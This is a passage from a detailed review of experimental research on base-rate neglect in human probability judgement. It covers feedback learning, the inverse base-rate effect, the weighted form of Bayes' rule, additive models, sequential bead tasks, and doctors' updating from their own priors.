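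The students then did another 199 rounds with the same figures. After every round they learned whether the project had succeeded, and a list on the screen showed all the earlier results. Over 200 rounds, a student would see about 58 positive tests. If 80% were the right answer, about 46 of those projects would have succeeded, but only about 24 did.

This is strong evidence, but the students learned only part of what they could have from it. Their average answer after a positive test fell from 64% to 53% in the first hundred rounds, and was still 54% at the end. If one person had given these average answers and put full weight on the evidence, their prior weight would have risen from about 0.5 to 0.7. But most students ended up in one of two groups. About 35% were still within ten percentage points of complete neglect, and a similar share were within ten points of the frequencies they had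 seen.

### Why the control group did better

Another 64 students did the same task without knowing the figures. They knew that the test had some fixed reliability and that some projects were successes, but had to learn everything else from the outcomes. Their first answers were naturally poor, averaging 60% after a positive test, and 45% of the students answered 50% to both questions. By the last round their average after a positive test was 46%, closer to the correct 41% than the average for students who had known the figures from the start.

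The difference came from the students who had ignored the base rate completely at the start. After 200 rounds, they still put the probability of success after a positive test at 61% on average. The other students who knew the figures averaged 45%, about the same as the control group.

Esponda and colleagues suspected that the figures had made these students too confident in a wrong answer. To test this, they repeated the experiment with 70 students in San Diego and told those whose first answer was wrong that it was wrong, but not what the right answer was. This message alone brought the average after 200 rounds down to 42%. Students who had begun by completely neglecting the base rate now learned about as well as the rest, so they had been able to learn from the feedback all along.

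Confidence can also stop people from looking at feedback. In another version, students could lock in their answers at any point and see no more results, although this did not let them go home early. Of those who knew the figures, only half chose to see more than 20 rounds and 4% saw all 200. Of those who didn't know them, 94% chose to see more than 20 rounds and 34% saw all 200.

The researchers then made the feedback easier to use. A table on the screen showed how often each combination of test result and outcome had occurred, and the percentage of successes after each test result. The students could have worked all of this out from the list of earlier results. Every 20 rounds, they had to copy the information from the table, which ensured that they had read it. Average answers after a positive test fell to 44% among students who knew the figures and 41% among those who did not, and the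 remaining difference was not statistically significant.

To separate confidence from attention, the researchers used a model in which a person's belief is a weighted average of the first answer and the frequency observed so far:

belief = [η × first answer + σn × observed frequency] / (η + σn)

Here n is the number of relevant results the person has seen. Confidence, η, is the number of observations the person's first answer is worth to them, and attention, σ, is the share of the results they effectively take in. These are hard to tell apart from learning speed alone, because either a high η or a low σ can slow learning. The researchers therefore assumed that students with the table took in every result, estimated confidence from those groups, and used that estimate to work out attention in the original groups.

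For positive tests, they estimated confidence at 4.2 and attention at 0.10 for students who knew the figures, and 2.2 and 0.18 for those who didn't. The 58 positive tests therefore counted as about six fully absorbed results for students who knew the figures and about ten for the others. By the last round, lower attention accounted for roughly half the gap between the groups and greater confidence for the rest. This split assumes that the table changed only attention, but it might also have shaken some students' confidence by showing a figure such as 41% beside their answer of 80%.

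### Learning a frequency or learning the rule

Answers to a final problem suggest that the control group's success did not come from skill in using base rates. After showing both original groups a summary of many more results, the researchers gave everyone a new problem with stated figures and no feedback. In this problem, 95% of projects were successes and the test was right 85% of the time. The correct probabilities of success are 99% after a positive test and 77% after a negative one, while ignoring the base rate entirely gives 85% and 15%.

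This time the control group did worse. In that group, 37.5% of answers ignored the base rate completely, compared with 17% among students who had known the original figures. Only 1.6% of the control group gave the correct answers, compared with 12.5% of the others. The control students had learned how often projects succeeded after a positive test, which was all the first task required. When they had to combine a base rate with a test's accuracy, many made the mistake the other group had made in the first round. Some students in that other group had evidently learned from seeing their own reasoning fail, though most still did not solve the new problem.

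The researchers found a similar pattern in a voting problem that people tend to misread as a choice about risk. After feedback, people who had not received the relevant figures again made better decisions than those who had. The difference disappeared when a more complicated description made people less sure of their first answers. Feedback outside the laboratory is rarely as good as it was in these experiments. A doctor may never learn what happened to a patient who tested negative, and does not see the same test applied 200 times with immediate, accurate feedback.

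### Learning categories by trial and error

In category-learning experiments, people see one case after another, guess which category each belongs to and find out whether they were right. They see no percentages and usually don't have to estimate any until the end. People often become sensitive to base rates this way. In *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, Wismer and Bohil (2017) showed people bars of different heights from two categories, one three times as common as the other. To make few mistakes, a person should demand stronger evidence before choosing the rarer category, like the eyewitness in Birnbaum's version of the cab problem.

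People who guessed the category of each bar during training shifted their cut-off further in this direction than people who only watched. A memory task immediately after the feedback, meant to keep people from reasoning about it, made no difference to those who had guessed. Wismer and Bohil conclude that people learn base rates from experience mainly without deliberate thought. This may help explain why someone can respond sensibly to a base rate in practice but mishandle it in a written problem.

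Other experiments of this kind have found base-rate neglect. In 1988 Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower had people diagnose a long series of imaginary patients, 25% of whom had a rare disease and 75% a common one. One of four symptoms occurred in 60% of patients with the rare disease and 20% of those with the common one. Among patients with this symptom, the two diseases were therefore equally common, since 0.25 × 0.6 and 0.75 × 0.2 are both 0.15. But after training, people judged that a patient with the symptom was more likely to have the rare disease than the common one.

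A naive Bayes model suggests one way to reach that answer without neglecting anything. Such a model treats the symptoms as independent of one another within each disease, so it multiplies the prior odds by a separate likelihood ratio for every symptom that is present or absent. The other three symptoms occurred in 40%, 30% and 20% of patients with the rare disease, and in 30%, 40% and 60% of those with the common one. If a patient has the first symptom and none of the others, the odds of the rare disease are

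1/3 × 0.6/0.2 × 0.6/0.7 × 0.7/0.6 × 0.8/0.4 = 2, or a probability of 67%

If the other symptoms are unknown, the same model gives 50%. Someone who took "a patient with this symptom" to mean a patient with only this symptom would have been right to favour the rare disease. Participants may not have read the question that way, but the possibility that they did makes their answers weaker evidence of base-rate neglect.

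### The inverse base-rate effect

Douglas Medin and Stephen Edelson reported a stranger result in the same year. *Neural correlates of the inverse base rate effect* describes the usual form of the experiment, in which people learn to diagnose two invented diseases, one three times as common as the other. Every patient has symptom A, such as earache. Patients with the common disease also have symptom B, such as a rash, and those with the rare disease also have symptom C, such as back pain. People learn the diagnoses almost perfectly. In *Model-based fMRI reveals dissimilarity processes underlying base rate neglect*, accuracy averaged 98% over the last four of 12 training blocks.

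The experimenter then presents new combinations without feedback. Given symptom A alone, people tend to choose the common disease, which is consistent with the base rates. They usually do the same given all three symptoms, though less reliably. But given B and C together, they tend to choose the rare disease. B and C point to different diseases, so the base rate seems to be the only remaining reason to prefer one, and people go against it. If they were simply neglecting the base rate, they would have no preference.

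They are not obviously wrong, because no patient in training has B and C without A, so there is no observed frequency to compare with their choice. Naive Bayes can still provide an answer. Suppose training includes 30 patients with the common disease and 10 with the rare one. B never occurs with the rare disease and C never occurs with the common one, so using these frequencies directly would give the new patient zero probability under either disease. A standard remedy is to add two imaginary patients to each disease, one with every symptom and one with none. The likelihood of C under the common disease is then 1/32, and the likelihood of B under the rare disease is 1/12.

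For a patient with B and C but not A, the odds of the common disease are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratios for A's absence, B's presence and C's presence:

3 × (1/32)/(1/12) × (31/32)/(1/12) × (1/32)/(11/12) = 0.45, or a probability of 31%

So the model also favours the rare disease, even though it gives the base rate full weight. The patient doesn't fit either disease fully, because A is missing and, for each disease, the patient has a symptom that has never occurred with it. Each mismatch counts nearly three times as heavily against the common disease, because its symptom pattern is based on more patients. Together, the two mismatches outweigh the base rate. When the patient has A alone or all three symptoms, each disease has only one mismatch, and the model slightly favours the common disease, at 56%.

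This reproduces the direction of people's choices on all three tests, but two results count against it as an explanation. When people see A alone, they typically have a strong preference for the common disease, but the model predicts only a weak one. The model also fails when the two diseases have no symptom in common. If patients with the common disease have D and E, and patients with the rare disease have F and G, the model gives a patient with D and F a 68% probability of having the rare disease, but people tend to choose the common one. The model's result for B and C also depends on treating the absence of A as evidence. When the calculation includes only the symptoms that are present, the common disease is more likely, at 54%.

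In 1996, the psychologist John Kruschke proposed an explanation that depends on the shared symptom, A. Because the common disease appears more often, people learn it first and associate both A and B with it. When patients with the rare disease appear, A leads people to the wrong diagnosis, so they learn to attend to C, the symptom that distinguishes these patients. C therefore becomes a stronger sign of the rare disease than B is of the common one, and people diagnose the rare disease when B and C appear together. On this account, the effect should not occur without a shared symptom, because people would not make the early mistake that draws their attention to C.

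Other researchers think people reason their way to the rare disease. People know the common disease well, see that the new patient does not match it, and choose the alternative. The model in *Model-based fMRI reveals dissimilarity processes underlying base rate neglect* includes a version of this idea, since it treats dissimilarity to known cases as evidence. Some critics go further and dismiss the effect as the response of puzzled participants to a contrived problem. However, people show a similar preference when experimenters teach one disease first and the other later. They tend to diagnose a patient who has symptoms B and C with the disease they learned second, which suggests that learning order contributes to the effect along with rarity.

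## Experiments that measure the weights of prior and evidence

Most of the experiments described so far show whether people underuse a base rate, but not by how much. A single answer cannot settle that, because many combinations of weights could have produced it. In the weighted form of Bayes' rule,

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

the prior weight a and the evidence weight b are both unknown, so it takes at least two problems to find them.

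Suppose someone sees a red ball that is four times as likely to come from urn A as from urn B, and each urn had an equal chance of being chosen. The correct probability that the ball came from urn A is 80%, but they say 70%. Because the prior odds are even, the prior weight a has no effect, and the evidence weight b must be log(0.7/0.3) / log 4, or 0.61. They then judge the same ball when urn A had only a 20% chance of being chosen. The correct answer is now 50%, but they say 55%. If b is still 0.61, a must be 0.47. In real experiments, researchers use many problems and find the pair of weights that best predicts all the answers.

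Estimating one weight while assuming the other is correct can be badly misleading. An analyst who saw only the answer of 55% and assumed this person gave the prior full weight would calculate an evidence weight of 1.14 and report overreaction to evidence. If urn A had started at 80% instead, the same person would have answered 82%, where 94% is correct, and the analyst would have calculated an evidence weight of 0.08. Benjamin and colleagues warn about both errors. They argue that people underweighted both the prior and the evidence in data published by Dale Griffin and Tversky in 1992.

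### From Grether to the pooled estimates

In Grether's 1980 experiment, participants saw six balls drawn from one of two urns and guessed which urn they came from. Some earned a bonus for a correct guess. Red balls made up two thirds of urn A and half of urn B, and the prior probability of urn A was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. In some cases, the sample resembled one urn but the other was more probable. Four red balls out of six match urn A's proportions exactly, but urn A is only 1.4 times as likely as urn B to produce them, so urn B is still more probable if the prior for urn A is 1/3. Three red balls match urn B's proportions, but urn A is more probable if its prior is 2/3.

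According to Benjamin, Grether's participants were especially likely to choose an urn when the sample matched its proportions. Grether's later experiments gave much less clear results, and the effect has not been consistent across studies. Because participants chose an urn instead of stating a probability, the size of each coefficient also depends on how consistently they chose. Such choices make it easier to compare the two weights with each other than to measure how far each is from 1.

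Later experimenters mostly asked people for probabilities. Benjamin pooled results from 16 papers in which people saw a whole sample at once. He separately pooled results from eight papers in which people received evidence in stages and gave a new answer after each stage.

| Experiments | Prior weight (a) | Evidence weight (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample at once | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Whole sample at once, paid for accuracy | 0.43 | 0.38 |
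| Evidence in stages | 0.88 | 0.53 |

All these estimates are clearly below 1, so on average people underuse both the prior and the evidence. People paid for accuracy used the evidence better, but not the prior. The paid and unpaid experiments may have differed in other ways, but careless answers from unpaid volunteers evidently can't explain the neglect. Results varied widely across studies. In two of the seven experiments that used whole samples and varied the prior, people gave the prior too much weight. In the experiments with staged evidence, the prior weights ranged from 0.51 to 1.88.

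The weight of 0.88 applies every time a person updates, so even though it is close to the correct value of 1, after five updates the original prior counts for only 0.88⁵, or 53%, of what it should. The average also includes people who don't update. In several studies, between a third and a half of participants did not change their answer after a new piece of evidence. Repeating the previous answer amounts to a prior weight of 1 and an evidence weight of 0, so including these people makes the group appear to neglect the prior less and the evidence more.

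Staged evidence can also make the prior weight seem lower than it is. The analyst uses each answer as the prior for the next one, which causes this bias if people report their beliefs imprecisely. Two of the eight papers corrected for this statistically, and their results barely changed.

*The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) estimates how much weight individuals gave the base rate when they solved a wide variety of abstract problems. The average weight was 0.45, where 0 is complete neglect. About 12% of the answers agreed with Bayes' rule and 5% ignored the base rate completely. By comparison, 36% of Bar-Hillel's participants answered 80% to the cab problem, which ignores the base rate. The paper attributes the difference partly to the abstract wording of its problems and partly to their variety, since the classic problems were already known to provoke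 neglect.

### Two groups of people

Stengård, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, object that almost all the evidence for neglect comes from one type of problem, in which the base rate is very low, the hit rate high and the false-alarm rate low. Ignoring the base rate in these problems always makes the answer too high, so a researcher can't easily tell neglect from excessive trust in tests or a habit of giving large numbers. In other problems, ignoring the base rate can make the answer too low. If 70% of people have a condition, and a test has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, a positive result makes the condition 78% probable, but someone who used only the likelihoods would answer 60%.

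Stengård and colleagues therefore gave people problems from a much wider range and fitted models to each person's answers separately. The usual signs of neglect appeared across this range, so they are not limited to problems with rare diseases and accurate tests. But people fell into two groups, one that ignored the base rate almost entirely and one that took almost full account of it.

If people generally divide into groups as they did in this study, the pooled prior weight of 0.6 describes few of them and mainly reflects how many people are in each group.

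The researchers compared Bayesian models, additive models (in which people add up the figures) and heuristic models (in which people follow a simple rule of thumb). A Bayesian model best described the people who used the base rate, and an additive model best described those who ignored it. Heuristic models did poorly. The preprint of *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect* reports that no single model was best for everyone. A Bayesian model whose priors were too conservative was best overall, with the additive model close behind.

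### Adding instead of multiplying

A linear-additive model multiplies each figure in the problem by a fixed weight and adds the results. Here is an example for someone who hardly uses the base rate, with weights invented for illustration:

answer = 0.1 × base rate + 0.6 × hit rate + 0.3 × (100% − false-alarm rate)

With the mammogram problem's figures of 1%, 80% and 9.6%, this person answers 75% (0.1 + 48 + 27.1). The table shows what happens if only the base rate changes.

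| Base rate | Bayes' rule | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 75% |
| 10% | 48% | 76% |
| 50% | 89% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 84% |

In the additive model, raising the base rate by ten percentage points always raises the answer by one point, whereas under Bayes' rule the effect depends on the other figures. Suppose a test is positive for half of the sick people and half of the healthy ones. A positive result is then uninformative, and the correct answer is the base rate. If the base rate is 10%, the correct answer is therefore 10%, but the additive model gives 46%.

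People can also add the figures while giving the base rate a large weight. If the weight is 0.5, raising the base rate from 1% to 10% moves the answer by 4.5 points, when it should move by 40. On the narrow range of problems that researchers usually studied, this person would seem to neglect the base rate despite giving it a large weight. Some apparent neglect may therefore come from the way people combine the figures. That can't fully explain the first group's answers, though, because they gave the base rate hardly any weight, and adding doesn't require a low weight.

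Juslin (2015), in *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference*, explains why people would add by pointing to the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. In this account, people consider one piece of information at a time and adjust their estimate after each. Multiplying is harder because the size of each adjustment has to depend on the other pieces. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) cite research on judgements based on several cues, which typically finds that people combine them by adding. Rusconi, Marelli and colleagues (2013), in *Integration of base rates and new information in an abstract hypothesis-testing task*, also interpret their results as additive. Both the priors and the new evidence predicted people's judgements in their task, which had no stereotypes or stories.

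If people add the figures, as this explanation holds, they should do well when the figures are given as logarithms, because Bayes' rule is then a sum. Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) predicted that this format would reduce base-rate neglect immediately, and that people would learn to use it easily while still struggling with multiplication. It is hard to see why logarithms would help if people neglected base rates because they judged by resemblance or thought base rates irrelevant.

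A good fit to the additive model does not prove that people add. Someone who answers one problem in ten with the base rate, six in ten with the hit rate, and three in ten with 100% minus the false-alarm rate never combines the figures, yet their average answer matches the formula above exactly. Stengård and colleagues fitted each person separately, so the fit can't come from mixing people who use different rules, but it could still come from individuals who switch between rules. Their finding that heuristic models did poorly is also in some tension with the analysis of more than 10,000 answers described earlier, in which six simple rules accounted for about 64%. Perhaps people who solve many similar problems in a row settle on a way of using all the figures, whereas people who see only one or two take a shortcut.

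*Two base rates, two weights* (2026) keeps the multiplication but adds a weight. In Bayes' rule, the probability of having a condition after a positive result is the hit rate times the base rate of the condition, divided by the base rate of positive results. A person may underuse either base rate. In the mammogram problem, 10.3% of women test positive. Someone who ignores both base rates answers 80%, the hit rate, while someone who uses the base rate of cancer but ignores that of positive results answers 0.8%, as some students did in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's experiment. A single prior weight can't sensibly describe both people, and the second would not usually count as neglecting the base rate.

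The two groups may differ partly in understanding. In *How Deep Is Your Bayesianism?* (2022), Stengård, Juslin and van den Berg gave people three tasks that required them to combine earlier information with new data. Even by a lenient standard, only 58% showed that they saw the need to consider both, and 25% saw that the more precise information should count for more. Only 12% solved the tasks that required them to tell P(H|E) from P(E|H). Many people who recognize that the prior matters therefore still can't work out how to use it.

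### How a low prior weight plays out over time

A prior weight below 1 has stranger effects when evidence keeps arriving, because each new belief becomes the prior for the next. Write ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on for the log likelihood ratios of successive pieces of evidence, and start from even odds. After the first piece, the log odds are bℓ₁. After the second they are abℓ₁ + bℓ₂, and after n pieces

log odds = b × (ℓₙ + aℓₙ₋₁ + a²ℓₙ₋₂ + … + aⁿ⁻¹ℓ₁)

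Each piece of evidence counts for less every time another arrives. With a prior weight of 0.88, the first of eight beads counts 41% as much as the last (0.88⁷ ≈ 0.41).

The order of the evidence therefore matters, although under Bayes' rule it should not. For example, suppose one box has 60% blue beads and 40% green, and another has the reverse. Someone sees four blue beads and then four green ones drawn from one of the boxes. The evidence is balanced, so the probability that they came from the mostly blue box should be 50%. A person with a prior weight of 0.88 and an evidence weight of 1 would estimate 37%, or 63% if the green beads came first.

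Such a person also never becomes certain. Even if every bead were blue, the weights 1 + a + a² + … would add up to at most 1/(1 − a), which is 8.3 when a is 0.88. An endless run of blue beads would therefore count as only about eight, and the person's confidence would level off at 97%. In practice the beads are mixed. After 200 draws from the mostly blue box, a Bayesian would typically have odds of about ten million to one in favour of the right box. This person's belief would hover around 66% and often fall between 46% and 82%, depending on the last few beads. Benjamin and colleagues describe this combination of moderate beliefs and constant movement as characteristic of base-rate neglect over time.

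A low prior weight also means that weak supporting evidence can lower a belief, as in the earlier example of a fall from 80% to 75%. In odds, belief falls whenever

(likelihood ratio)ᵇ < (prior odds)¹⁻ᵃ

With the pooled prior weight of 0.6 and, for simplicity, an evidence weight of 1, a person who is 90% sure (odds of 9) needs evidence that favours their view by a factor of 9⁰·⁴, or about 2.4, to stay that confident. Evidence that favours it by a factor of 2 should raise their confidence to 95% but instead lowers it to 88%. Stronger beliefs need stronger evidence to sustain them. At 99%, any evidence with a likelihood ratio below 6.3 lowers confidence. An evidence weight below 1 makes the effect larger.

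Benjamin and colleagues know of only two studies that asked for probabilities when the base rate and the evidence pointed the same way, a study by Griffin and Tversky and one of Bar-Hillel's problems. Both support the prediction. Benjamin and colleagues also describe some consequences for persuasion. An advertiser whose customers already think well of a product may do better to withhold mildly favourable news, because it would prompt them to reconsider. An advertiser with a bad reputation may gain from releasing even bad news. And a person who pays for information to become sure enough to act may go on paying indefinitely if they don't foresee that they will give their earlier evidence less weight over time.

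### Eight beads at a time

In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022) tested these predictions online with boxes of beads. One box held mostly blue beads and the other mostly green, in proportions of 51 to 49, 60 to 40, or 90 to 10. The computer picked a box at random and drew eight beads from it one at a time. Participants estimated the probability that each box had been picked, before the first bead and after every bead, and they earned more if they reported their true beliefs.

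Each pair of sequences contained the same beads in opposite orders, with most of the beads favouring the correct box coming early in one and late in the other. The 151 people in the first study ended up more confident in the correct box when the supporting beads came late, and the difference grew as the order became more lopsided. People also tended to change their beliefs less when a bead agreed with what they already thought. A low evidence weight alone would produce neither result, because it shrinks the effect of every bead equally. A second study with 91 people replicated the main findings.

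The neglect at each step was fairly mild. Nearly 93% of the first group had prior weights above about 0.75, and some had weights above 1, meaning that they strengthened their earlier beliefs. People seem to have varied along a range, whereas Stengård and colleagues found two groups. An important difference between the tasks is where the prior comes from. In the bead task, it was the person's own last answer, which few people would discard entirely. In a word problem, someone else supplies the base rate.

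The second study also recruited people with high and low scores on a questionnaire about unusual beliefs, such as delusions. High scorers had somewhat lower prior weights (a modest correlation of −0.25), but the two groups did not differ on a simpler measure, how much the order of the beads affected them. The first study found no relationship, though few of its participants had high scores.

How strongly old evidence fades depends on whether people update in steps. They could instead remember all the beads and judge them together, in which case the prior weight would apply only once. Benjamin cites two experiments in which people gave different answers depending on whether the same evidence arrived in one batch or several, which suggests that they do not pool it. But asking for an answer after every bead may encourage people to update in steps. Ashinoff and colleagues note that recent evidence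 has a stronger effect when people answer repeatedly than when they answer only at the end.

Some experiments have also found that the earliest evidence has more influence than evidence in the middle, a pattern the fading formula cannot produce. Benjamin attributes this to a different bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence in line with what one already believes. The two biases could operate together, making people remember their first and latest impressions best, but Benjamin found no experiment designed to detect both.

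### Weights that depend on the problem

Experiments show that a and b change from one problem to the next, although the formula treats them as fixed for each person. In 1972, Kahneman and Tversky described two decks of cards to participants. In the first deck, two thirds of the cards were marked X and the rest O, and in the second the proportions were reversed. They told different groups about samples of different sizes, each with two thirds X. Benjamin gives the median judgements of the probability that the sample came from the first deck, and we can calculate the evidence weight from them.

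| Sample | Correct answer | Median answer | Evidence weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 X, 2 O | 80% | 68% | 0.54 |
| 8 X, 4 O | 94% | 70% | 0.31 |
| 40 X, 20 O | 99.9999% | 70% | 0.06 |

People gave almost the same answer each time, apparently because they responded to the proportion of Xs and ignored the number of cards. We can infer little about how these people would treat a single card from an evidence weight of 0.06 for the largest sample. Across the experiments that Benjamin pooled, the average weight was 0.70 for a single draw, compared with 0.20 for samples of all sizes together (see the table above).

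People overreact to evidence when it is weak enough. Griffin and Tversky told people how often one outcome had occurred in 12 trials and asked which of two processes had produced it. When the outcome had a 60% chance under one process and 25% under the other, people greatly underreacted to the strong evidence. Seven occurrences should have made them 95% sure of the first process, but the median answer was 60%. When the chances were 60% and 50%, the evidence was weak, and ten occurrences justified only 80% confidence, but the median answer was 85%. The implied evidence weights are between 0.1 and 0.3 for the strong evidence and between 1.1 and 1.3 for the weak.

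Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found the same pattern in abstract experiments, a more realistic experiment, sports betting and financial markets. They suggest that people know which way evidence should move their beliefs but are unsure how far, so they update by a moderate amount whatever its strength. On this account, the same error produces overreaction to weak evidence and conservatism when evidence is strong, so which one a researcher finds depends on the strength of the evidence used in the study.

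The setting of a problem may matter as well as its numbers. Researchers discovered conservatism with urns and base-rate neglect with stories, so the kind of problem could partly explain why the two biases differ. In *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*, Kopp (2025) examined this by asking 48 people to judge 12 scenarios, including urn problems and everyday ones, that required them to combine a prior with evidence. Kopp treats conservatism and neglect as different weightings that depend on context. Bordalo and colleagues' results with matched urn and cab problems also suggest that the setting matters.

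### Noise and mental samples

Another explanation for low prior weights is that people have only a blurred sense of their own prior. If someone knows that their memory is unreliable, discounting it is reasonable. Suppose that the prior log odds a person meets in life vary around zero with a variance of V, and that memory adds random error with a variance of E. The best estimate of the true prior is then

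V / (V + E) × the remembered prior

The fraction in front is the weight on the prior. It equals one half if the error varies as much as the priors themselves, and only a person with perfect memory should use a weight of 1.

This explanation predicts that people with less consistent answers will also have lower prior weights, since both result from the same noise. Ashinoff and colleagues measured how much each person's answers varied after identical runs of beads. Across the 267 participants in their two studies, this variability had a correlation of −0.46 with the prior weight, as predicted. A rival explanation, that people discount old evidence because they suspect the box may have changed, did not predict this correlation in this task, and the additive account doesn't obviously predict it either.

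Inattentive people might also answer erratically and have low fitted weights. Ashinoff and colleagues simulated people who gave noisy answers for unrelated reasons, and found that this noise did not bias the estimated weights. They also found that people with low prior weights did not respond unusually fast or slowly. The beads stayed on the screen after each draw, which is harder to accommodate because participants who distrusted their memory of an earlier belief could have worked it out again from the beads. A stronger test would be to change the noise directly, for example by showing some people their previous answer, and see whether their prior weights rise.

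In other theories, the noise comes from how people form a probability estimate. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) proposes that people estimate a probability by recalling instances and counting them, but sometimes miscount. If the chance of miscounting an instance is d, an event with true probability p gets an average estimate of d + (1 − 2d)p, which is closer to 50% than p is. The paper tested the theory on the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. People whose estimates were noisier committed the fallacy more often (correlation 0.57), whereas a rival model based on averaging predicted the reverse. This is evidence that noise can produce a bias usually blamed on representativeness, but the test did not involve base rates.

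The Bayesian sampler, which Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed in 2020, assumes that people recall or imagine only a few instances and adjust for the small sample. If three out of three imagined patients have cancer, it would be rash to answer 100%. In a simple version, a person imagines five patients and adds two more, one with cancer and one without, before working out the share. This again moves estimates towards 50%. The two theories predict nearly the same averages, so to tell them apart researchers have to compare how much people's answers vary.

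Neither theory explains the classic errors if the noise affects only the final answer. In the mammogram problem, a miscounting rate of one in ten would raise the average estimate from 7.8% to 16%, and relying on five imagined cases would raise it to 20%. Such noise cannot raise the average above 50%, but people commonly answer 80%.

Noise in the prior can distort the answer much more. Suppose the person imagines five women to judge how common cancer is, and adds two as before. On average, this turns a base rate of 1% into 15%. If they then apply Bayes' rule perfectly, they get 60%. A base rate of 30% would become 36%, a much smaller change. On this version of the theory, neglect should be worst when base rates are extreme and almost disappear when they are moderate.

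That fits the prominence of rare diseases in the literature, but Stengård and colleagues found neglect well beyond them. It is also unclear why people would need to imagine cases to grasp a base rate printed in front of them, so the theory seems better suited to base rates learned from experience. If noise were the main cause, prior weights would presumably vary gradually from person to person, as they did with the beads. Noise alone does not easily explain why people split into one group that uses a stated base rate almost fully and another that hardly uses it.

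## Judgements from priors people already hold

As the cab problem showed, people may have good reason to hold a prior other than the stated base rate, and an analyst who overlooks this may mistake their answers for base-rate neglect. Researchers can avoid this by asking people for their own priors or by choosing topics people already know about. Studies using these methods have produced very different results. In some, people disregarded a prior they had just stated, while in others their predictions closely matched Bayes' rule.

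### Drawing a prior

A single number may not be enough to describe a prior. Imagine two people who each expect one third of the chips in a bag to be red. The first thinks the bag is either all red or all blue, with a one in three chance of red. The second is certain that exactly a third of the chips are red. If they see one red chip, the first should conclude that every chip is red, while the second should not change the estimate. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022) gives a less extreme example, in which two people again expect a third of the chips to be red, but one thinks the bag is mostly one colour and the other expects a mixture. After a single red chip, the first should expect 71% red and the second 43%.

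Howe and colleagues asked people recruited online to draw their beliefs about a bag of chips as a chart with eleven bars. The bars showed how probable they thought it was that 0% of the chips were red, that 10% were, and so on up to 100%. In the first experiment, 107 people drew a prior, saw four red chips and one blue, and drew a second chart. Other participants who saw the chips without first drawing a prior produced much the same charts, so drawing the prior did not noticeably change later answers.

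The researchers then estimated two weights for each person. The first, β, describes how much of the stated prior the person used:

prior used = β × stated prior + (1 − β) × flat prior

A flat prior makes every proportion equally probable. The second weight, γ, is the same as the evidence weight b. It multiplies the number of chips of each colour, so someone with a γ of one half treats four red chips as two. For both β and the prior weight a, 1 means full use of the prior and 0 means complete neglect, but values in between have different effects. If there are two hypotheses and one has a prior of 1%, a β of one half raises that prior to 25.5%, while a prior weight of one half raises it to 9%. β could not go above 1, so the method could not detect people who gave their prior too much weight.

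One problem is enough to estimate both weights because a chart contains much more information than a single answer. Neglecting the prior moves the peak, while underweighting the evidence lowers it. The table shows how individuals' weights varied after five chips.

| Source of the prior | Almost ignored it (β below 0.1) | Used it almost fully (β above 0.9) | Underweighted the chips (γ below 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
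| Drew their own, first experiment | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Drew their own, third experiment | 44% | 23% | 52% |
| Received the average of other people's priors | 26% | 41% | 71% |
| Received a prior with a peak at 80% red | 39% | 3% | 39% |

About half the people who drew their own prior then ignored it. Disbelief in an experimenter's figure cannot explain this, since they weren't given one. People used a prior more when the researchers supplied it, even though it was close to the average of the priors that others had drawn for themselves.

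However, the charts people drew may not show what they really believed. Nobody had told them anything about the bag, and Howe and colleagues acknowledge that people may have been less confident in their priors than their charts implied. The bars also started at random heights. The researchers excluded people who moved no bars, but someone who adjusted only a few would have submitted a prior they did not hold, and would then have seemed to neglect it.

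This criticism does not apply to the supplied priors, but people had some reason to doubt those, because the instructions attributed them to an earlier participant who had done the task several times. The results for the prior that peaked at 80% are also harder to interpret. The chips were 80% red too, so either using the prior more or giving the chips more weight would have made the peak sharper.

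Howe and colleagues expected people with a low β to have a high γ, but found no clear relationship between the two in any experiment, so neglect and conservatism seem to vary independently. In the first and third experiments, most values of β were close to 0 or 1, similar to the two groups that Stengård and colleagues found with word problems.

### Doctors' own beliefs

People have little reason to hold a firm belief about a bag of chips, but doctors have treated patients and read about the tests they use. *Physician Bayesian updating from personal beliefs about the base rate* (Rottman, 2016) compared 214 doctors' judgements with what their own beliefs implied. About 70% of the doctors were residents, still in specialist training.

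The doctors read about a 53-year-old woman with severe abdominal pain and six weeks of alternating constipation and diarrhoea. They estimated the probability that she had colorectal cancer, then what it would be after a positive or negative result on each of four tests. Two other versions of the case added symptoms, such as weight loss, and a family history of the disease. The average estimates before testing were 10%, 29% and 53% for the three versions. At the end, the doctors estimated each test's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and their estimates were fairly close to published figures.

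Rottman used these figures to calculate the posterior each doctor should have reached, and estimated the prior and evidence weights. The table compares these weights with those from other studies.

| Judgements | Prior weight (a) | Evidence weight (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, after a positive test | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Doctors, after a negative test | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Social judgements, range across experiments | about 0 to 0.43 | 0.19 to 1.97 |
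| Social judgements, prior and evidence both from own beliefs | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| Urn experiments, whole sample at once (pooled) | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The doctors used their priors more than people did in the abstract word problems described earlier, where the average weight was 0.45. Rottman considers the results among the most optimistic in the literature. After a positive test, though, the weight doctors gave their priors was only slightly above the pooled figure for urn problems. The doctors differed more from participants in the urn studies in how well they used the evidence.

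Weights below 1 can still produce large errors. A doctor who gives the woman a 10% chance of cancer before a stool test, and believes the test has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, should raise the probability to 24% after a positive result. With weights of 0.66 and 0.83, the doctor would raise it to 36%. After any positive test, the doctors also tended to raise their estimates by an extra amount that did not depend on how good they thought the test was, which would push the answer above 36%. By the doctors' own figures, about 64% of judgements after a positive test were too high. So were 66% of those after a negative test, because the doctors did not lower their estimates enough.

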